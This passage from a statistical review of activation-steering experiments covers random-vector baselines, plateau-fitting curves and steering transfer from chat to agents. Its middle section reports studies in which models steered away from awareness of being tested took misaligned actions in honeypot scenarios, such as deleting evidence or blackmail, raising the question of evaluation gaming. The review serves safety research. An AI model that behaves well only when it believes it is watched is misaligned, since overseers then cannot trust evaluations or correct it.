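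| Family | 95th percentile of the average shift | Vectors that matched 4.23 | Corrected p | Vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | none |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The real vector beat the isotropic and subspace families but missed the threshold against the sign-randomised one.

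The isotropic vectors produced an average shift of 1.12, more than a quarter of the real effect. If reversing a vector simply reversed its effect, this average would be zero, because a random vector and its opposite are equally likely. Part of the shift must therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. An experimenter who compared the real vector only with the unsteered model would attribute that part to the concept.

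However, disturbance alone cannot explain the real vector's effect. When Luo and colleagues reversed the vector, the shift became −3.90, whereas a generic disturbance would have pushed the score in the same direction both times. Reversing the vector takes only one more run and is worth doing in any sweep where the rate can both rise and fall.

### Why scrambled labels are hard to beat

Many of the sign-randomised vectors were close to the real one, so the test partly compared the real vector with near-copies of itself. All four that matched its effect had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93, and across the whole family the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

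An extreme case explains why. If every pair of examples gave exactly the same difference, reversing some of the differences and averaging would only shrink or flip that one vector. Scaling it back to full length would restore either the real vector or its exact opposite, so about half the "random" vectors would be perfect copies. Real pairs agree less than this, and Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for how widely the cosines spread:

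spread of the cosines ≈ A = (typical size of a pair's difference along the real vector) ÷ (typical size of the whole difference)

Both sizes are root-mean-square averages over the pairs. For the Qwen vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for isotropic vectors. Collecting more pairs would not help, because the number of pairs cancels out of the ratio. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and example set, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

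The comparison may be hardest to pass for the vectors that work best. Braun and colleagues found steering more reliable when the pairs' differences point in a consistent direction, and that is also when scrambling the labels preserves the most of the original vector.

Luo and colleagues keep the result despite the overlap. The p-value is valid if, were the labels meaningless, each pair would be equally likely to have its labels swapped. But the overlap limits what the comparison can distinguish, so they recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

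### Passes, failures and what a failure means

The full procedure also tests the questions that steering affects worst. Luo and colleagues take the seventh-lowest of the 128 individual shifts, roughly the bottom 5%, and require it to beat the random vectors too. For the real vector this shift was −1.5, so seven questions moved at least that far in the wrong direction. It failed the test against all three families of random vectors, with p-values from 0.79 to 0.97, so the Qwen vector failed the procedure overall.

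A procedure that nothing could pass would make such a verdict worthless. Luo and colleagues checked this with vectors for other behaviours, using 512 items and 999 random vectors per family:

| Vector | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Continue English text in French | pass | pass |
| Make text less toxic | no pass | pass |

It is therefore possible to pass the procedure, but none of the three results that passed still did so when the analysis allowed for a small departure from the assumption about the labels. These runs also scrambled the labels in a more balanced way, so the cosines measured for the sycophancy vector do not apply to them.

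They warn that failing the test does not prove a vector has no effect. A vector passes only if every component of the test succeeds, and nobody has measured how large an effect must be for the worst-questions component to detect it. They advise building vectors with a known cosine to the real one, and measuring how close a vector must be for the test to detect it, before concluding that there is no effect.

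A pass has limits as well. Grouping all 960 vectors by their cosine with the real one gives this profile:

| Approximate cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector with a cosine of 0.30 with the real vector produced almost three-quarters of the effect. Isotropic random vectors practically never get that close, since 0.30 is about 20 standard deviations from their average. Outperforming them therefore shows that the real vector points into the right region of a very large space, but many other vectors in that region would work nearly as well, including some that represent a different concept. The profile pools families of vectors that differ in more than their cosines, and it covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

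Comparing a vector with random directions doesn't show whether its concept has the right name. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on 64 facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. They scored two models in two ways each. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three fell when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models contradict users, which looks like honesty if the test includes only mistaken users. Buchan's tests with opposing claims guard against the same error.

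Vectors built for other traits are a useful comparison. Yap measured five vectors on five traits, and all of them mainly raised autonomy. The vector meant for persistence raised persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29. A comparison with random vectors would probably not have shown this. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its awareness of being evaluated about as much as features related to scheming did. An experimenter who had tried only the scheming features could easily have reported a link between scheming and evaluation awareness.

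### Steering against awareness of being tested

Developers who steer against a model's awareness of being tested rely heavily on control vectors, because their conclusion depends on the steering vector doing what its name implies.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes steering the model against 14 vectors related to awareness of being tested. It used 100 honeypot prompts, which give the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Ten of the vectors were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. Without steering, the model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against each of the 14 vectors made it mention testing less often, and some also produced misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering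 with ten randomly chosen features of the same length had a smaller effect on the mentions and produced no misaligned actions.

This is fair evidence that the direction mattered, but it is weaker than it first looks. Ranking one vector against ten random ones can't give a p-value below 0.09, and the 8–9% is the best result out of 14. The ten designed features had the same length as the ten random vectors, so if the labels meant nothing, the highest of those 20 rates would still belong to a designed feature half the time. Counting how many vectors had any effect is more informative. If, say, five of the 20 had produced misaligned actions, all five would be designed features by chance only about 1.6% of the time.

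The comparison may also have favoured the designed vectors, because Anthropic tuned the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without degrading the text. It matched the features on length, but the random ones may still have disturbed the model less, and it did not match the four contrastive vectors on length. The card says the vectors may mix awareness of testing with something closer to ethics. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, given what the features and prompts are about, but says it can't rule it out. Adding more random vectors to the comparison would not rule it out either.

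The effect also depended on the test. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, misaligned actions rose from zero to one or a few cases, and on a test about financial crimes they stayed at zero. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the strongest vectors had effects clearly above the range for the random features.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead built its controls in the same way as the real vectors, using pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. These controls are stricter than random directions because they also come from differences between real texts. Anthropic steered at a relative strength of 0.1, roughly the highest strength possible before the model's output became strange. The rise in misaligned behaviour described earlier came mainly from one of four vectors for test awareness, while the other three and the controls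 had much smaller effects. To account for picking the strongest of four vectors, Anthropic would need to compare its effect with that of the strongest control in each of many random sets of four.

On tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector, although it had plenty of room to rise. Weak steering is not an obvious explanation, because some of the vectors greatly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested.

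A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the method in 2026 on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. These details come from *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's write-up by Smith. One control vector, built from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector built from Hua et al.'s prompts contrasting evaluation with deployment. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led to frequent remarks about being tested and no blackmail.

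The shelf vector would therefore have passed the reversal check, since its effect flipped with its sign. A vector from a single pair of sentences keeps every accidental difference between them, and one of those may matter in the blackmail scenario. Some effects also changed direction as the strength increased.

The evidence seems to favour relying more on unrelated vectors as controls, whereas the news summary concludes that they are not a neutral baseline and that laboratories should rely on them less. When a control moves behaviour as much as the designed vector does, it shows that the designed vector's effect is not unusual. One or a few controls are not enough for a baseline, because each is a single draw from a wide range of possible effects. A reader's replication posted under *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* has the same weakness. The model's power-seeking score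 was 19 without steering, 33 and 42 with two designed vectors, 13 with a third, and 24 with one random vector. With only one random vector, p cannot be lower than one half.

According to the summary, the UK team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the same institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) also judge that the more advanced methods of examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

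A stronger audit would build perhaps 99 control vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, match them to the designed vector on divergence, and rank them at several strengths. Testing several strengths matters as much as adding controls, because both system cards report these effects at only one strength per experiment. Their results therefore can't show whether the effect levels off as strength increases, and the 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5 is not an estimate of the most misbehaviour steering could produce.

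## Fitting the whole curve to locate a plateau

An experimenter can fit a single curve to the results at every tested strength and use it to estimate the rate at untested strengths such as 3 and 5, the point where the climb ends, and how much of the climb is still to come. A comparison at one strength can't show where the effect levels off, and a comparison between two strengths ignores the strengths in between.

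Fitting all the strengths together improves precision only modestly. If the labels at different strengths are independent, comparing the two ends of the flat stretch in the invented sweep gives a rise of 2.5 points, plus or minus 20. A straight line through all four nonzero strengths gives 1.5 points, plus or minus 19. Even ten evenly spaced strengths, with 40 items at each, would only reduce the uncertainty to about 14 points. Most of the extra information comes from the assumed shape of the curve, which limits how much the rates at neighbouring strengths can differ, so a wrong shape can produce estimates that are precise but wrong.

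### The logistic and the Emax curve

The usual choice is the four-parameter logistic:

p(α) = L + (U − L) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(α − m)))

L is the lower level, U the upper level, m the midpoint (the strength at which the rate is halfway between them) and k the slope, which sets how abruptly the rate rises. The fitted curve's S-shape resembles the one that theory predicts for a concept's probability.

Beyond a strength α, the rate still has (U − L) ÷ (1 + e^(k(α − m))) left to climb. The plateau begins where that remainder equals the margin δ:

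start of plateau = m + ln((U − L)/δ − 1) ÷ k

If the rate climbs 34 points in all, with a midpoint of 1 and a slope of 2, the plateau starts at about α = 1.4 with a margin of 10 points and at about α = 1.9 with a margin of 5. An experimenter who reports where a plateau starts should therefore also report the margin.

Drug researchers have a similar problem when they look for the lowest dose that gives nearly the full effect. They often use the Emax model:

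p(α) = E₀ + Emax × α ÷ (ED50 + α)

E₀ is the response at dose zero, Emax is the largest possible change, and ED50 is the dose that produces half of that change. Raising α and ED50 to a power gives an S-shaped version. The basic model suits a sweep that starts at zero, because its curve begins exactly at the unsteered rate. The logistic's lower level may lie well below the unsteered rate, and an experimenter can't estimate that level properly without testing negative strengths.

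MCP-Mod, another method from drug trials, uses several candidate curves instead of one. Researchers list the curves before the trial and test for each shape, correcting for the number of tests. If at least one test is significant, they fit the shapes that passed, choose one or average several, and estimate the dose that gives the effect they want. In the invented sweep, the jump between α = 0 and α = 2 would be enough to pass the testing step, so passing it would not be evidence of a plateau.

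### Which shapes fit the sweep

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so a fair comparison has to penalize them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) starts with the curve's misfit, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the curve and a perfect fit to the counts, and adds 2 for each adjustable number. The curve with the lowest AIC is preferred. Each curve's weight is proportional to e^(−AIC/2), scaled so that the weights sum to 100%.

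The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter equal to the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is 5.3 for the 200 labels in the sweep. BIC weights approximate the probability of each curve, assuming all the curves were equally plausible before the data were seen.

| Curve fitted to all five strengths | Adjustable numbers | Misfit | AIC weight | BIC weight |
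|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 15.2 | under 1% | 10% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 2 | 6.8 | 11% | 47% |
| Peak (parabola in log-odds) | 3 | 1.9 | 46% | 37% |
| Four-parameter logistic | 4 | 0.1 | 43% | 7% |

The logistic fits almost perfectly but ranks first under neither AIC nor BIC. It uses four parameters to describe five counts, and two of them describe a part of the curve where the sweep has no data. Replacing it with the Emax model, which fits about as well with three parameters, raises the weight of a levelling-off curve to 67% under AIC and 50% under BIC. Because these weights depend on which levelling-off curve is included, even with the same data, they are a poor basis for announcing a plateau.

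The calculation also treats the labels as independent, although the same 40 prompts produced them at every strength. A better model would give each prompt its own baseline tendency to show the behaviour. That could make the comparison more precise if the labels are stable, but it could not replace data from the missing strengths.

The straight line in log-odds is also a logistic curve, but its lower and upper levels are fixed at 0% and 100%. On the invented data, it predicts 75% at α = 8 and keeps rising after that. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show how fitting such a curve can go wrong when real behaviour levels off below 100%. They asked language models whether using a tool would be wise in a described situation, and fitted this two-parameter curve to each model's rate of "Yes" answers. The horizontal axis was a score from −3 to 3 for how much the tool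 would help, not a steering strength.

For 21 models with a well-determined midpoint, the median rate was 13% to 17% when the tool would do harm, 40% at a score of zero and 43% to 52% when it would help. In nine of these models the rate never reached 50%, but the fitted curve still crossed 50% because its upper level was fixed at 100%. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and rank of the midpoints. They also found that a step function, with one rate for harmful or useless actions and another for helpful ones, predicted unseen answers about as well as the logistic curve, which was reliably better in only three of the 21 models.

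### What the missing strengths would reveal

The invented sweep has no strength between 0 and 2, where the whole rise took place. This table shows the number of items out of 40 that four quite different curves predict, including at two strengths that the experimenter did not test:

| Steering strength α | Observed | Logistic, midpoint 0.3 | Logistic, midpoint 1.7 | Emax, ED50 of 2 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
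| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 | not tested | 27 | 14 | 21 | 20 |
| 2 | 27 | 27.5 | 27 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 28 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 27 | 28 |
| 6 | 27 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 29 | 29 |
| 8 | 28 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 30 | 27 |
| 12 | not tested | 27.5 | 27.6 | 31 | 10 |

The two logistic curves are practically identical at every tested strength, although one has its midpoint near the start of the gap and the other near the end. Almost any midpoint between 0 and 2 would fit if the slope were steep enough. The experimenter can say that a logistic plateau would start at or below α = 2, but not whether α = 0.5 would have been enough. Repeating the five original strengths with 1,000 prompts would not answer this question, but a run at α = 1 would largely settle it.

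The upper level appears better determined because the results at four strengths agree, but this precision comes partly from the choice of a logistic formula. A logistic steep enough to rise within the gap cannot keep climbing slowly afterwards, but an Emax curve can. The Emax curve in the table has an upper level of 85% and climbs from 60% to 75% between α = 2 and α = 8, which exceeds a margin of 10 points. Its misfit is only 1.9 higher than that of the best Emax curve, and a likelihood test at the 5% level would need a difference of 3.8 to reject it.

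The problem is worse when every tested strength lies below the midpoint. There, the logistic is close to an exponential curve:

p(α) ≈ L + (U − L) × e^(k(α − m))

Doubling the total rise and moving the midpoint up by ln(2)/k leaves this expression unchanged. An experimenter can therefore use the data to estimate how fast the rate is growing, but not where it will level off. Estimating all four numbers requires testing strengths around the midpoint and well to either side of it.

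At the other end, the peaked curve predicts only ten items at α = 12, while the others predict 27 or more. One more run could therefore rule out either the peak or the plateau, provided the text is still coherent.

### Checking whether the sweep went far enough

Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, propose a simple check for a sweep that ends too soon. They work on responses that rise from zero and level off, as in gas adsorption or enzyme reactions. Their check is

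r = [f(max) − f(max/2)] ÷ f(max)

where f(max) is the response at the largest input tested and f(max/2) the response at half that input. It gives the share of the final effect that arrived over the last doubling. A value near zero means the curve had nearly stopped rising. A large value means it was still rising at the edge, so the experimenter needs a wider range before claiming a plateau.

Navabi and Takoudis average r over 500 posterior draws, which are possible curves sampled according to how well they fit the data and the model's prior assumptions. For steering, f should be the change from the unsteered rate. In the invented sweep, the change is 35 points at both α = 4 and α = 8, so r is zero. For the Emax curve with an ED50 of 2, r is 0.17.

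The spread of r across the draws is worth reporting along with its average, because the average can hide a lot of uncertainty. If an experimenter draws a separate rate for each strength, without assuming any shape for the curve, the 95% interval for r extends up to about 0.5, so as much as half of the total effect could have occurred between α = 4 and α = 8.

Navabi and Takoudis tested the check on simulated curves, with 20 noisy measurements per curve. The curves reached 95% of their full height at an input of 2.0 seconds. When the measurements ran up to 5 seconds, r averaged 0.057. When the measurements stopped at 0.5 seconds, r averaged 0.335, and a cutoff of 0.15 flagged 84% of the runs.

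Without the check, the fits to the short runs showed no sign of a problem. They placed the saturation point at 0.46 seconds, where the response was only 59% of its true maximum. The interval around that point was 0.16 seconds wide, compared with about 3.2 seconds for the longer runs. A narrow interval around the estimated start of a plateau can therefore be a sign that the sweep never reached the plateau.

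No single cutoff works in every case. A cutoff of 0.15 gave a false-alarm rate of 2% when the measurements ran to 5 seconds but 32% when they ran to 2.5 seconds, even though both ranges included the saturation point. In a steering sweep, the experimenter may be unable to extend the range because the model's output becomes incoherent at higher strengths. If r is large at the highest coherent strength, the effect was still growing at the end of the usable range.

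The start of a plateau is hard to locate even with a long enough sweep, because the curve is nearly flat there. In the simulations, an error of one percentage point in the curve's height moved the estimated 95% point by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Similarly, in steering, the standard error with 40 items is about 7 points. On a logistic curve that climbs 34 points with a slope of 2, an error of that size would shift the estimated 95% point by roughly two units of α.

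The fits in these simulations could rise or stay level but never fall. Navabi and Takoudis warn that fitting such a model to data that rise, peak and decline will produce a rising curve, with no sign that anything is wrong. They recommend it only where the response is known not to fall. Steering effects often fall at high strengths, so an experimenter should compare the fits of a rising curve and a peaked one before relying on r.

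### Curves for the same vector in chat and in an agent

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, by Lucas Pinto, fits logistic curves to real steering data on a larger scale. Pinto steered models toward refusing requests in ordinary chat and in an agent, where the model works in a loop and can call tools. Each model received about 200 requests at every steering strength in each setting and answered with greedy decoding. Pinto fitted a four-parameter logistic curve to the data from each setting, then subtracted the chat midpoint from the agent midpoint.

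To qualify for fitting, a sweep needed at least five strengths in each setting, spanning at least a factor of four and with some on each side of the midpoint. Pinto ran a small pilot in chat to find where the curve rose, then placed the strengths around that rise. The invented sweep would not qualify, because it has only four nonzero strengths and they probably all lie above the midpoint. Pinto also found 25 sweeps covering both settings in an earlier study's raw records, but only one met the rule.

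To compute the intervals, Pinto resampled whole requests 10,000 times and refitted both curves each time. Using the same requests in both settings did not narrow these intervals. Such pairing cancels shared variation in the difference between two rates at one strength, but Pinto notes that the difference between fitted midpoints doesn't benefit in the same way.

| Model | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Shift and 95% interval |
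|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) |

The strengths are in each model's own units, so only the direction and relative size of the shifts can be compared across models. As an agent, Gemma reached half of its full effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, and Qwen2.5 7B did so at 63%. Llama needed about 21% more strength as an agent than in chat.

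The result for Llama depends on which strengths are included in the fit. When Pinto left out those at or above the study's validity limit, the shift grew to 1.35, but its interval ran from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. An experimenter who chooses the fitting range after seeing both results could report either a clear shift or an uncertain one.

Pinto also used AIC to test whether the agent curve was better described as a sideways shift of the chat curve or a vertical stretch of it. The comparison included three models from this table, and the shift had the better AIC for all three, by 348 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 88 for Llama and 10 for Qwen2.5 3B. The exact formula had much less support. The four-parameter logistic had a better AIC than other S-shaped curves in only one of five pairs of curves, two of which came from steering away from refusal. The estimated shift kept the same direction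 across formulas, but its size varied by up to a factor of three.

### Why a ratio at one strength misleads

A common summary of such an experiment is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat, at one chosen strength. Suppose both curves run from no effect to full effect with a slope of 1.5, but the chat midpoint is 5 and the agent midpoint is 6:

| Steering strength α | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Ratio |
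|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.1% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 50% | 18% | 0.36 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.99 |

Someone who saw only the first row would think that steering hardly works in the agent, and someone who saw only the last row would think that it works equally well, but both rows come from the same curves. The ratio approaches 1 once both curves have levelled off, and by then it no longer shows where either curve rose.

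Pinto found the same pattern in the real data. From low to high strengths, the ratio rose from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama and fell from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5 7B. Either model could therefore appear to amplify or weaken steering, depending on the strength. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a strength of 9, and Qwen's was 1.04 at a strength of 53. Their intervals overlapped, although the models' midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

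### A midpoint produced by broken text

For OLMo-2 7B, the same fitting procedure gave a large but meaningless shift. In the agent, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and then dropped to −0.005 at 43. Only 23% of responses were coherent at 30, and only 1% at 43. Pinto's fit used only coherent responses, so the last point came from the responses to two of 200 requests.

A logistic can't both rise and fall, so the fit followed the drop and became a descending curve with a midpoint of 37.1, between the last two strengths. The chat midpoint was 16.7, so the apparent shift was +20.4, larger than any other positive shift in the study. Comparing the strengths at which each set of results first crossed one half gave a shift of −3.6 instead. Pinto concludes that the data cannot identify a shift for this model, and does not treat −3.6 as the corrected answer.

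The bootstrap did not reveal that the shift was false. Its interval ran from 18.9 to 21.8, because refitting the same unsuitable curve to similar data kept producing similar answers. The weighting made the problem worse. The fit gave more weight to strengths with less uncertainty, but the uncertainty at 43 was undefined and the software replaced it with the smallest allowed value, so the least reliable point received the greatest weight.

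Two other checks did catch the problem. Pinto excluded any model whose midpoint lay beyond the strength at which the real vector stopped separating the two settings more than random vectors did, and OLMo failed this test. Pinto also repeated the analysis in 56 ways, varying the formula, the range of strengths and other choices. Only a quarter of the OLMo analyses agreed on the direction of the shift, compared with at least 93% for the models that passed. An experimenter with a much smaller study can plot the raw rates over the fitted curve, mark the strengths where coherence collapsed, and refit without the highest strength.

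### Predictions that failed

Pinto recorded predictions before running the analyses, and several were wrong. An earlier study could not calculate a ratio for three model families because their responses were too close to a ceiling or a floor. Pinto expected the same problem, but could calculate a ratio for every model with well-chosen steering strengths, which showed that the earlier ratios were missing because of the strengths used rather than the models.

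Pinto also predicted that a single measured ratio would be compatible with zero shift in each of the three cases where the test was possible. This held in two of them. A ratio at one strength can therefore sometimes rule out a zero shift, even though it can't determine the shift's size.

The most serious failure was a formula that predicted the shift from measurements taken before any text was generated. It had ranked the first four models perfectly, and the ranking was still perfect when a fifth was added. For Gemma, Pinto predicted a positive shift, the largest of six after adjusting for the models' different scales, but the measured shift was clearly negative. Five models were too few to show that the formula worked, however well it fitted them, and the same caution applies to a plateau model that closely fits five steering strengths.

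### When one strength and the whole range disagree

Dong and colleagues' study also includes a steering experiment in which the two kinds of analysis give different results. They steered 16 models toward using a tool and tested them on up to 600 requests, half of which called for a tool. Their main measure was the criterion, a score for how reluctant a model is to act, whether or not action is appropriate. A negative change means the model became less reluctant.

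For each model, they tried a range of strengths, including negative ones, and kept those at which the model could still tell the two kinds of request apart about as well as before. They chose the kept strength with the lowest criterion and ran McNemar's test there on the requests that did not call for a tool. Separately, they calculated how much the criterion changed across all the kept strengths.

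| Model | Corrected p-value at the chosen strength | Change in criterion across the range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.037 | +0.05 |
| Phi-4 | 0.004 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.62 | −0.34 |

Gemma 3 27B acted significantly more often at the chosen strength, −32. Across the whole range of strengths, however, the criterion hardly changed, and the small change was toward acting less. Control vectors of the same length shifted the criterion about ten times as much. There may be a real effect confined to strengths near −32, but selection is a simpler explanation. The researchers chose that strength because its criterion was lowest, then tested it on the same requests. The correction for testing 15 models doesn't account for the search over strengths within each one.

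Phi-4's typical change in the criterion shrank from −0.03 to −0.01 when Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength on one half of the requests and measured the effect on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the change ranged from −0.06 to +0.11. For the other four models they checked this way, the criterion fell on every split, and the typical change on the unseen half was within 0.02 of the change on the full set.

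Qwen3 14B shows the opposite disagreement, with a larger change across the range but no significant result at the chosen strength. The test used only that strength and only requests where the model should not have acted, so it could miss a change at other strengths or on other requests.
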